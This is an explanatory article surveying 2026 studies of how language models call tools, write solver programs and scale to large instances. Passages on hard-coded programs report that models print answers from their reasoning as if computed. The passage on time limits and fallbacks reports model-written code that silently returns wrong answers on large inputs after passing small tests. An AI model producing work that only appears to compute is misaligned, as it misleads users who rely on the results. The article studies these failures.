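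Mistral called the algorithm too rarely on the squares. Its score rose almost in proportion to the number of calls, from 12% when the researchers allowed calls on 20% of instances to 25% at 40% and 35% at the 56% that it chose itself. It must therefore have got almost nothing right without a call, while its calls succeeded about 62% of the time. If that rate had held for the remaining squares, always calling would have raised its score from 35% to about 62%. Llama always called the algorithm on the squares but never gave a correct answer, slightly worse than its 2% on word problems.

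Larger models also skip calls that would help. On word problems with large numbers, GPT-5.5 often didn't call the calculator when doing so would have corrected a wrong answer. Arithmetic errors may be harder to predict when the question doesn't state the calculation. Wu and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, which cuts off long unaided calculations, so the models may have needed the calculator more than they would in ordinary use.

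### Needless calls

Models also make the opposite mistake and call a tool for problems they would have solved without it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without tools. The researchers classed a problem as easy for that model if at least half of the attempts succeeded, and hard otherwise. They then gave each model the option to run Python.

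| Model | Easy: unaided → with Python | Calls per easy problem | Hard: unaided → with Python | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 95% | 0.10 | 11% → 17% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% → 86% | 0.86 | 12% → 63% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% → 73% | 0.44 | 23% → 69% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% → 94% | 0.98 | 9% → 20% | 1.26 |

Gemini 3 Pro called Python about as often on easy problems as on hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called it more often on the easy ones. For three of the four models, access to Python lowered accuracy on easy problems. Zeng and colleagues think the calls add text that distracts the model without giving it new information.

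Tool calls probably caused only part of the loss on easy problems. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per easy problem, so it used the tool on at most a tenth of them, yet its accuracy fell by more than 4 percentage points. To cause that whole drop, the calls would have had to ruin over 40% of the answers they affected. The extra instructions about tools in the prompt may also have contributed. The researchers also seem to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to score unaided reasoning. Lucky attempts therefore raise the unaided score on easy problems, and unlucky ones lower it on hard problems. This exaggerates both the loss on easy problems and the gain on hard ones, though probably not by much.

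Calls can make results worse on difficult problems too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.5, on complex questions, with code execution turned off for the main runs. In earlier runs with code execution on, the models had tried brute-force computations that led to timeouts and errors, and they had generally done worse than without it.

Zeng and colleagues trace needless tool calls partly to models misjudging what they can do unaided. They estimated each model's ability from 1,024 unaided attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved unaided more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call on problems they solved unaided less than 20% of the time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) likewise found that models called tools too often in some contexts and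 too rarely in others. Making a model call tools more or less often across the board cannot correct both mistakes.

The other explanation is the reward that models receive in training. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, a call is worthwhile if

P(correct with the call) − P(correct without it) > (λ/R) · (extra cost of the call)

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. If training rewards only the final answer, λ is zero and the right-hand side vanishes. A call then pays off even if it improves the chance of success by one in ten thousand. In one training run with such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. This explains wasteful calls but not harmful ones, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to make calls that lower its accuracy.

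The researchers tested a remedy based on each explanation. One remedy was to collect pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and train models to prefer the one with few. After this training, ReTool-32B, which had already learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, made 83% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The other remedy was to reduce the reward for a correct solution by 0.05 for each call. This cut calls by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, and the average accuracy of each changed by about one percentage point. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, however, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40% to 36%. With only thirty problems, the drop may be chance, but the penalty may also have discouraged some calls that the model needed.

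Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found this side effect when they discouraged calls through the prompt. Their tasks had three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for 235 × 48, and a hard one for a product in the trillions or the determinant of a 5 × 5 matrix. By default, the models called tools too often, with Llama-3.3-70B making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models also skipped calls on hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

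Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool sometimes made their results worse. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83% to 48% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

The same researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, recorded just before the model began to answer, to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time. The researchers used its prediction to start the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

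The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. A classifier trained on 900 labelled tasks can extract the information, but the model may not be able to use it. The test tasks were also of the same types as the training tasks, so the classifier may partly have recognized the type, although the researchers report that the method also works on other tasks.

A classifier of this kind predicts whether unaided reasoning will fail, but not whether a call will succeed. When Wu and colleagues used a similar classifier to decide when Mistral should make a call on the word problems, the calling rate rose from 5% to 43% and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%.

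For exact computation, the harm from wrongly deciding whether to call the algorithm depends on the size of the instance. A needless call on a small instance wastes some time and may lower accuracy by a few points. A missing call on a large instance lowers accuracy by t − u, which approaches t as unaided reasoning breaks down. Developers who know that calls work well for a task are therefore safer requiring them on large instances than leaving the choice to the model.

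### Solving the problem before writing the program

A model required to write a program may not use that program to solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's code for Game 24 is an early example, and newer reasoning models have far more room to solve a problem before they write any code. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined the reasoning traces that formalizers write before their programs. They count any text in a trace as solver-like behavior if it tries, assigns or rules out values for the problem's unknowns, because this is the solver's job. Working out how to express the constraints does not count.

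One of their examples is a puzzle that seats Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must sit somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy can't sit in chair 1. A formalizer should create a variable for each person's chair, state the two conditions and leave the rest to the solver. A trace shows solver-like behavior if it goes on to work out the seating itself, for example by reasoning that Bob can't be in chair 1 either, so Ann must be, and that Bob can take chair 2 and Cy chair 3. This reasoning takes one sentence with three chairs but can take thousands of tokens on larger problems.

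The study tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 problems from each of four datasets. In Calendar Scheduling, the task is to find a meeting time that suits everyone, and in Meeting Planning, it is to plan an itinerary for meeting friends in different places. ZebraLogic contains logic grid puzzles, and BlocksWorld contains block-stacking puzzles like those in Apple's study. The models wrote some programs in plain Python, where they had to program the search themselves, and others in a declarative language, where a solver or planner did the search. For BlocksWorld they wrote PDDL, which describes planning problems, and for the other datasets they wrote input for a solver called Z3. The models were instructed to let the program solve the problem and not to solve it in the trace.

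This produced 2,000 traces with programs. Another language model, Gemma 4, labelled the traces paragraph by paragraph and agreed with a human on 103 of 110 paragraphs. In 85% of the traces, it found passages of solver-like behavior, where DeepSeek worked on the problem itself instead of leaving that work to the program. These passages took up 24% of all reasoning tokens, and in 77% of the traces they contained a complete answer. DeepSeek spent an average of 6,123 tokens per trace on this work.

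On two of the four datasets, the amount was greater for the largest third of the problems than for the smallest third.

| Dataset | What grows | Solver-like tokens per trace | Accuracy of the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | friends to meet | 3,873 → 10,971 | 70% → 51% |
| ZebraLogic | size of the grid | 532 → 4,148 | 90% → 78% |

The model's reasoning in text did not grow on Calendar Scheduling or BlocksWorld, or for GPT-OSS on ZebraLogic. Where it does grow, delegation loses one of its main advantages. The program should take over the work that increases with problem size, but the model also does much of it.

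Larger problems could cause both the extra reasoning and the falling accuracy, so Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem, adjusting for model, dataset and language. When the solver-like share of the trace was ten percentage points higher, accuracy was 0.7 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2). For every thousand additional solver-like tokens, accuracy was 0.5 points higher (interval −0.2 to +1.3). The amount of solving in the trace thus had no detectable link with accuracy. BlocksWorld was a partial exception, where more solving was associated with slightly higher accuracy.

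Doing a little solving may help a model write code that runs. The program crashed 25% of the time when the trace contained no solving, compared with 12% otherwise. However, traces without any solving may also differ in other ways.

### Programs that inherit the trace's answer

Reliability depends more on how the program uses an answer from the trace. In the seating example, an independent program would search all the arrangements without using the answer. A hard-coded program would just print "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". A partly fixed program might set Ann's chair to 1 and search only for the other two, and a steered program might search every arrangement but start with the one from the trace.

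Most programs were independent, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took some or all of their answer from the trace. Of these, 47 were hard-coded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered. Hard-coding was rare overall but common for one model on one dataset. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs for its 100 problems in Meeting Planning in Python.

The type of program makes a large difference when the answer in the trace is wrong.

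| Type of program | Programs with a wrong answer in the trace | Correct output anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 (32%) |

Hard-coded programs scored zero almost by definition, because they print an answer that was already wrong. Independent programs, which did a real computation, gave the right answer in 32% of cases even though the model had reasoned badly. In 37 of the 84 cases, these programs computed the same wrong answer as the trace. One likely reason is that the model misunderstood a constraint in both places, although the labelling model may also have missed some subtler copying.

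When the answer in the trace was correct, at least 93% of the programs of every type were also correct, including all 26 hard-coded ones. A test that checks only outputs cannot distinguish hard-coded programs from programs that search unless the answer in the trace is wrong, in which case a hard-coded program silently returns a wrong answer.

Hard-coding also distorts the accuracy formula. Every hard-coded program counts as a call, but its chance of success is that of unaided reasoning. If a share h of the calls is of this kind, then

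t = (1 − h) · t′ + h · u

where t′ is the success rate of programs that really compute the answer. With illustrative values of t′ = 0.9, u = 0.5 and h = 0.4, t falls to 0.74. A log of tool calls would show that the model delegated every time.

### Hiding the values

The models devoted more of their traces to solver-like reasoning when they wrote Python than when they wrote Z3 or PDDL. In Meeting Planning, the solver-like share was 20 percentage points higher for Python than for Z3. Z3 finds the order in which to visit the friends by itself, but in Python the model has to program that search, and working out an order in text may be easier. In BlocksWorld, the share was 16 points higher for Python than for PDDL. Part of that gap may be due to the PDDL prompt, which included a ready-made formal description of the starting position and the goal.

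Warnings in the prompt had a modest effect. Amonkar and colleagues tried two, one against working out the answer in advance and one against doing arithmetic with the given values. Each reduced the solver-like share by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. GPT-OSS's hard-coded programs for Meeting Planning fell from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with the other, but many of the new programs still relied on decisions from the trace. Partly fixed programs, which typically followed an order of friends chosen in the trace, went from 11 to 15 with one warning and to 7 with the other.

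The researchers also put five problems into one prompt to make solving them all in text more work. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62%, but the rest of the reasoning shrank about as much, and accuracy dropped by 5.9 percentage points.

Withholding the numbers from the model worked. The researchers replaced every value in the problem with a placeholder, so the model might read that Person1 is at location L1 from time T1 to time T2. They numbered the placeholders in random order, so T1 was not necessarily earlier than T2. The program received the real values only when it ran. A model that doesn't know the times can't work out a schedule or print one, so it can only describe how to find one.

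With the placeholders, solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to +5.9), so it at least did not noticeably suffer. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, where hard-coding had been most common and accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. The placeholders corrected 28 problems there, and in 13 of them the original program had copied something from the trace.

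Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders with only two models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, and on two datasets, Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. Separating them may take little effort in an application that already keeps its data in a file or database, but a user who types a paragraph about next week's meetings mixes the two together. Placeholders reduced the number of tokens in GPT-OSS's reasoning by 31% but increased it by 54% for Qwen, apparently because Qwen wrote extra text to prepare for values the placeholders hid, such as a time slot that ends at 24:00.

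## Choosing an algorithm that still works on large inputs

Even a program that searches for an answer, instead of printing one from the reasoning trace, can be too slow. This is rarely noticeable on small instances, because even an inefficient search finishes on them in a fraction of a second. On an instance twice as large, the same program may run for days.

### A delivery round with 8, 15 and 25 stops

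Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits n stops and returns, and the task is to find the shortest route. The simplest program measures the length of the route for every order of the stops. There are n choices for the first stop, n − 1 for the second and so on, which makes n! orders.

Dynamic programming saves work by storing the answers to smaller problems. If the van has visited stops A and B and is now at C, the best way to continue doesn't depend on whether it went to A or B first, so the program can keep the shorter of the two routes and discard the other. For every set of stops and every stop in that set, it stores the length of the shortest route that leaves the depot, visits exactly that set and finishes at that stop. To find this length, it tries each other stop in the set as the second-to-last. There are n(n − 1) ways to pick the last two stops, and each of the other n − 2 stops is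 either in the set or not, so the program takes about n(n − 1) · 2ⁿ⁻² steps.

The times in this table assume a million orders or steps per second, a plausible speed for plain Python.

| Stops | Every order | Time | Dynamic program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds | 3,584 | 0.004 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days | 1.7 million | 1.7 seconds |
| 25 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 490 billion years | 5.0 billion | 84 minutes |

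A 26th stop would multiply the number of orders by 26, while the dynamic program's work would slightly more than double. But the dynamic program is already nearing its limits at 25 stops, because it has to store about 420 million lengths. Compiled code that ran a hundred times as fast would finish in under a minute but need the same storage.

The number of steps a solver takes varies from input to input. It divides the possible rounds into groups and calculates, for each group, a length that no round in it can be shorter than. If that length exceeds the length of the shortest round found so far, the solver discards the whole group without checking each round in it. In bad cases, the time can still grow exponentially with the number of stops, but solvers usually handle 25 stops within seconds.

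All three methods find the shortest round for 8 stops without a noticeable delay, so a test at that size gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

### Brute force and better choices

Model-written code often times out because it relies on brute force, according to *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation. In one task, the program had to count the triples of whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to N for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. The model's program checked all N³ triples, which is a trillion for N = 10,000. A faster method uses the fact that all three numbers must leave the same remainder when divided by K. Twice that remainder must be a multiple of K, so the remainder is 0 or, if K is even, K/2. Counting the numbers from 1 to N with each of these remainders, cubing each count and adding the cubes gives the answer in a few operations.

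Models can also choose efficient algorithms. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to write programs that count structures in grid-shaped networks. One task was to count the ways to pair up neighbouring points, with any number of points left single. A ten-by-ten grid that allows a complete pairing has at least 2⁵⁰ such arrangements, about 10¹⁵, so a program that lists them all would take years. A dynamic program that sweeps across the grid needs on the order of 100 × 2¹⁰ steps, or about 100,000. Given the exact list of connections, the model's programs correctly answered 57 of 60 questions about grids from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10, with answers as large as 10³⁷. It probably helped that these are textbook problems with well-known fast methods.

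Handing the search to a solver also works well as instances grow. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of ten types of optimization problem, including the delivery round (the travelling salesman problem). GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept most or all of their accuracy on larger instances when they wrote programs for a solver, but lost much of it when they reasoned in text. However, only 83% of GPT-5.1's programs for the travelling salesman problem ran, compared with 99.6% for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On small instances, the small model Qwen3-4B did better reasoning in text than using a solver, because few of its programs ran.

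*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), reports that models in the same study changed method as problems grew. When travelling salesman problems went from 5 to 8 cities, the models stopped formulating the problem and fell back on greedy rules, which take whatever looks best at each step. The models were probably reasoning in text, since a program can easily try every order of 8 cities.

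### One solver, two languages

Wang and colleagues test the choice of method on a wider range of problems by comparing plain Python, Python with OR-Tools, and MiniZinc. The last two use the solver from OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimization library.

Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, ordering cars on an assembly line and packing squares. Of these, 58 require any solution that meets the constraints, and 42 require the best one. The original CP-SynC benchmark had one instance of each problem, which a reference program could solve within 30 seconds. The larger version has 4,577 instances, typically 60 per problem, at increasing sizes. The researchers dropped those that the reference solver couldn't settle within 256 seconds. Their success rates, including the 63.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex in plain Python, cover the remaining 2,565.

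For each problem, a model writes one program, which then has to solve every instance within 256 seconds. The model sees what kind of data to expect but not how much. Before the evaluation, the program runs on a small instance and then on a harder one with a 30-second limit. If the program crashes, returns badly formatted output or runs out of time, the model can revise it up to four times.

| Share of instances solved correctly | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
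|---|---|---|---|
| Python with OR-Tools | 43.9% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Plain Python | 29.1% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30.0% | 52.2% | 54.4% |

Python with OR-Tools ranked first for every model. Unlike plain Python, it leaves the search to the solver. In every language, most failures were instances where no answer was returned, nearly always because of a timeout.

OR-Tools and MiniZinc use the same solver here, so the solver can't explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues think the models are more familiar with OR-Tools' Python interface. Models have far more Python than MiniZinc to learn from.

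Familiarity with MiniZinc includes knowing which formulations are fast, as well as how to write valid syntax. In a second run of the experiment, about 80 of DeepSeek's MiniZinc descriptions compiled, judging by the researchers' counts, compared with 97 or 98 for the other two models. Broken syntax can therefore explain part of DeepSeek's low score but very little of the gap for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini. A valid and correct description can still force the solver to search far more than necessary, and avoiding this takes experience with the language. MiniZinc also has to translate each description into the solver's own format, which takes time on large instances. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Training a model on more MiniZinc and repeating the experiment would test the effect of familiarity directly.

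### The heuristic trap

The second run differed only in the prompt, which asked for efficiency as well as correctness and suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds and better search orders. Median speed-ups were small, between 1.03 and 1.12 times, and in the two Python-based methods, 40% to 63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer to solve with the second prompt.

Overall accuracy changed by less than four percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini, but DeepSeek's accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The stronger models also had large changes on individual problems, even though their average changes were small. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the heuristic trap, and they compared pairs of programs to see what had changed. All of these examples come from GPT-5.3-Codex.

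| Problem and language | Change under the efficiency prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-magic square, Python | Dropped the complete search for small squares and aimed most random swaps at the worst lines | 83% → 9% |
| Printing templates, OR-Tools | Replaced minimization with a series of trial values and added an unproved limit | 100% → 43% |
| Bus-driver shifts, MiniZinc | Fixed the number of shifts at the lower limit in the input | 75% → 8% |
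| Numberlink puzzle, MiniZinc | Added redundant constraints, from 40 lines to 156 | 100% → 0% |
| Knight's tour, OR-Tools | Built a tour with a classic rule and gave it to the solver | 7% → 57% |

The anti-magic square program replaced a complete search, which covers every possibility, with one that looks only where a solution seems likely. This kind of search can get stuck near an arrangement that no small change improves. The Numberlink description was logically correct, but on four of the six instances it became too large for the solver to load in time.

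Unproved limits can be harder to notice. In the delivery round, a model might speed up the search by allowing the van to drive from each stop only to its five nearest neighbours. This removes most possible rounds but often keeps the shortest. If the shortest round includes a long drive to a stop outside those five, though, the solver can't find it. The solver then returns the shortest remaining round and correctly reports that no shorter one exists under the constraints it received.

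In the knight's tour problem, a knight must visit every square of a chessboard once and return to its start. Any such tour is acceptable, so once the program has found one, restricting the solver to that tour is a safe shortcut. In an optimization problem, the same shortcut would require a proof that the restriction keeps a best solution.

The researchers found an unproved limit or a similar device in 13.5% of the OR-Tools programs, a switch to an incomplete search in 16% of the Python programs, and extra machinery in 29% of the MiniZinc descriptions. On the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex added limits, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, while DeepSeek's fell by 6.7. Many of GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were true, although it had not proved them.

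Features built into the solver were safer than search methods the model invented. For example, MiniZinc's "circuit" constraint requires the chosen connections to form a single loop, as in a delivery round. GPT-5.3-Codex used it on five problems under the efficiency prompt, with a median speed-up of 5.5 times and no marked loss of accuracy on any of them.

### Time limits and fallbacks

Models also change the search even when they aren't asked for speed. Wang and colleagues found that models often gave their programs a time limit for each instance, which stops the solver before it has finished. Some wrapped the solver call in code that passed hard instances to a hand-written Python loop. The researchers had to forbid both in the prompt to avoid measuring the models' fallbacks along with the solver.

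Although time limits were banned, models limited the search in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python program for packing squares into a larger square stopped searching after a fixed number of steps, and with more than 34 squares it didn't search at all. In both cases it returned a packing with every square in the same corner. DeepSeek's program for a chess problem tried 20 random starting points and then returned the squares row by row, with a comment in the code to "hope for the best".

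Such programs can pass a test on a small instance because the fallback never runs. On a large instance, they return wrong answers without warning, whereas a timeout would have shown the user that the search had failed. Gemini more often returned no answer in these cases. On the square-packing problem, it gave no wrong answers, while the other two models gave 60 each.

### Optimal answers to the wrong problem

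An answer that a solver reports as optimal can be wrong even when the model has set no limits. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 561 optimization tasks and ran the resulting programs with the commercial solver Gurobi. For each task, the researchers had a conventional formulation and one using an expert technique suited to the problem.

Of 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", and 338 of those (7%) returned the wrong objective value. The status applies only to the formulation the solver received, which may not match the task.

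Overall accuracy was 69%. Models solved 93.9% of tasks that split into independent parts, such as planning for several factories that share no resources, but only 27.3% of tasks designed for column generation, a method for problems with too many options to list. To pack items into as few boxes as possible, for example, a program could treat each combination of items that fits in a box as one option, but there may be billions of combinations. Column generation first solves the problem using only a few of them. It then uses the result to look for another combination that would improve the solution, adds it, and repeats until it finds no more.

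The 27.3% comes from only five tasks, which each of the 11 models attempted once. Of the 55 attempts, 15 were right and 26 ended with an "optimal" status but a wrong value, so slow programs were not the main problem. The wrong values may come from programs that stopped adding combinations too early, because the solver would then report the best packing for an incomplete list. The task descriptions may also be ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 91%, but solved none of the five tasks, while three other models solved three each.

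Correct programs differed greatly in speed. For each model, the slowest tenth of its correct runs took 68% to 76% of its total solver time. Median times were 23 to 36 seconds, but means were 151 to 247. A user who tries a few instances may therefore see only quick runs and get a very slow one later.

The generated programs took less solver time overall than the conventional formulations but about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the expert ones. In one task, departments had to move to different cities at the lowest cost, including the cost of communication between them. GPT-5.5's formulation had 5,472 yes-or-no variables, compared with 288 in the expert's, and took about 178 times as long to reach the same answer. But counting variables and constraints does not reliably predict speed. Among correct programs that were smaller than the expert's by the researchers' main measure, 61% were slower.

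Li and colleagues' results show how much speed depends on the formulation. They used one fixed set of data per task, so the results don't show how any one program's running time grows with input size.

### Large instances from operations research

*FrontierOR* (2026) tests programs on much larger data. Its 180 tasks come from published papers in operations research, the study of planning and logistics problems. Each task has one tiny instance and five large ones, and a typical large instance needs about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints in a standard formulation. Programs have an hour and a single processor core per instance. They are compared with Gurobi, which solves an expert-checked standard formulation under the same limits.

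| Model | Runs on the tiny instance | Valid solution on large instances | Also within 1% of Gurobi's or better | Also at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

Larger inputs cause only part of the drop from the first column to the second. The first column counts programs that run without crashing, even if their answers are wrong. Programs that give an invalid or poor solution to the tiny instance are not run on the large ones, and count as failures there. The last column measures speed relative to Gurobi, not exactness, and Gurobi did not prove its solution optimal within its one-hour limit on 52% of the large instances. Claude Fable 5 scores higher in this column on the 50 hardest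 tasks (51%) than on the full set because Gurobi is so slow on those tasks that it is easier to match.

The most common errors were missing or wrong constraints and output in the wrong form, such as incorrect field names. Programming mistakes came next, though they were the largest category for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Failures of the search method were a small share overall. These labels describe programs with confirmed errors, so we can learn little from them about programs that were correct but slow.

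Claude Opus 4.6 made a typical constraint error in a routing task. Its program numbered the stops in visiting order, a standard way to prevent separate loops. But it used one variable for both directions of each road, so taking a road between two customers required each to come before the other. The plan cost 78% more than the reference on the tiny instance. A small test can catch an error like this, but not an algorithm whose only fault is being too slow on large inputs.

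In a box-packing task, the choice of algorithm alone cut the running time from 306 seconds to 6.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was slower, used a variable for each type of item in each box, while GPT-5.6-Sol used column generation. Both packed everything into 53 boxes. Another task was to plan a tour that collected as many prizes as possible within a time limit, choosing among 500 places. Claude Opus 4.6 improved a tour through small changes and ended 7% to 20% below the reference. Claude Fable 5 gave a starting tour to a solver, which came within 0.01% of the reference in about the same running time.

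The models had difficulties beyond understanding the problem. When five of the stronger models also received the mathematical formulation for 50 tasks, their average rate of valid solutions went from 49% to 46%. The share that also matched Gurobi in quality and speed went from 29% to 28%.

Testing programs on large data helped much more. GPT-5.6-Sol revised Claude Fable 5's programs for the 50 hardest tasks, with up to 20 trial versions per task. Each version ran on one large instance, and the model received its speed, solution quality and any violated constraints. On the other four large instances, which were not used for revision, the share that matched Gurobi in quality and speed rose from 51% to between 76% and 78%, depending on how the revisions were organized. Testing on a single large instance was not always enough. One revised program for a cutting problem passed on the instance used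 for development but exceeded the one-hour limit on the other four, where the original program had succeeded.

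## Writing a large problem into the call without errors

A fast and correct algorithm still gives a wrong answer if the call contains the wrong data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu et al., 2023) examines the causes of 50 wrong answers from models that had a calculator or a search engine. Wrong inputs caused about 80% of the errors with the calculator and about 60% with the search engine. The remaining calculator errors came from wrong conclusions that the model drew after using the tool correctly.

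The models were GPT-3, Flan-UL2 and two versions of Flan-PaLM, which learned about their tools only from a few examples in the prompt. Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, considered training models to use tools more promising, and developers now do this routinely. The percentages are also rough because the sample was small. "Wrong input" includes both miscopying a number and misunderstanding which calculation a word problem needs. A longer problem gives a model more chances to miscopy a number, but it isn't necessarily harder to understand.

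### Three blocks and a hundred blocks

A formalizer only has to write down the problem, not solve it, so the length of its output should depend on the length of the description and not on how much searching a solution takes. For example, suppose that in BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle, block 3 sits on block 1, blocks 1 and 2 stand on the table, and the robot hand is empty. The goal is to have block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3.

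PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, splits such a problem into two files. The domain file contains the rules. For example, the hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The problem file contains the objects, the starting position and the goal:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects block1 block2 block3)
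  (:init (on block3 block1) (on-table block1) (on-table block2)
         (clear block2) (clear block3) (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on block1 block2) (on block2 block3))))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. A planner, a solver for this kind of problem, reads both files and finds six moves. The hand lifts block 3 off block 1, puts it on the table, picks up block 2, stacks it on block 3, picks up block 1 and stacks it on block 2. The model that wrote the file didn't have to work out any of these moves.

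The problem file has six starting facts and two goal facts. In general, n blocks need n facts about what each block rests on, one "clear" fact for each stack, and one for the empty hand. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 blocks, 22 of which start on other blocks and 78 on the table. Its file needs 100 + 78 + 1 = 179 starting facts and 100 goal facts. The output therefore grows from 8 facts to 279, while the number of ways to arrange the blocks grows from 13 to more than 10¹⁶⁰.

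All 279 facts have to be right, though. At a constant error rate, a model can make only about one error in 5,400 facts to produce a perfect file 95% of the time. The planner usually won't detect a mistake. If the model swaps blocks 1 and 2 in the starting position of the small example, the planner returns a plan that is valid for the swapped position. The plan's first move is to lift block 3 off block 2, but block 3 isn't on block 2 in the actual starting position.

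### Schedules and trips in everyday language

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether formalizers handle growing problems better than unaided reasoning does. Three of its four datasets, Calendar Scheduling, Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic, also appear in Amonkar's later study of solver-like behavior. The fourth is Trip Planning, where the task is to visit several cities using only direct flights.

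A problem with n unknowns, such as meeting start times, and d possible values for each has dⁿ combinations to search. A formalizer only has to declare the unknowns, their possible values and the constraints.

The study tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two models without a long reasoning trace (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model answered 100 problems per dataset in three ways: unaided, by writing plain Python, and by writing code for the solver Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

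The formalizers often did worse than unaided reasoning. The abstract gives 15 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset, but the counts in the text, 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, add up to 16. Plain Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings, so the figure in the abstract may have been taken from that comparison by mistake.

This comparison depends on both a model's unaided reasoning and the quality of its programs. Strong reasoning models can solve many problems of this size in text, which leaves little for a program to improve. Qwen2.5, the weakest of the six, did better as a formalizer.

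The effect of problem size is more worrying for delegation. Amonkar and colleagues ranked the problems by number of constraints and compared the top and bottom fifths, except for ZebraLogic, where they used the dataset's own four levels. With Python and revisions, accuracy on the most constrained problems was less than half of that on the least constrained in 10 of 12 pairings, excluding Calendar Scheduling, the easiest dataset. A fifth of 100 problems is only 20, so each comparison is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain ten drops of that size.

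Few of the programs failed because of syntax errors, and revision fixed most of those that did. The lasting problem was programs that ran but returned a wrong plan. The researchers read 80 programs with semantic errors, written by Qwen3 and GPT-5, and found that most of them, including 95% of Qwen3's, stated a constraint wrongly. For example, one program treated the start time of a period as its end. Missing constraints and mistakes in the search were much less common.

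In one of the study's sample problems, a single miscopied time can produce a wrong answer. James and John need an hour together between 9:00 and 17:00, and their calendars list six busy periods, so there are twelve clock times to copy. The only hour when both are free is 13:30 to 14:30. If a program records John's 12:30–13:30 appointment as ending at 13:00, it can return 13:00 to 14:00, which looks valid even though John is busy until 13:30.

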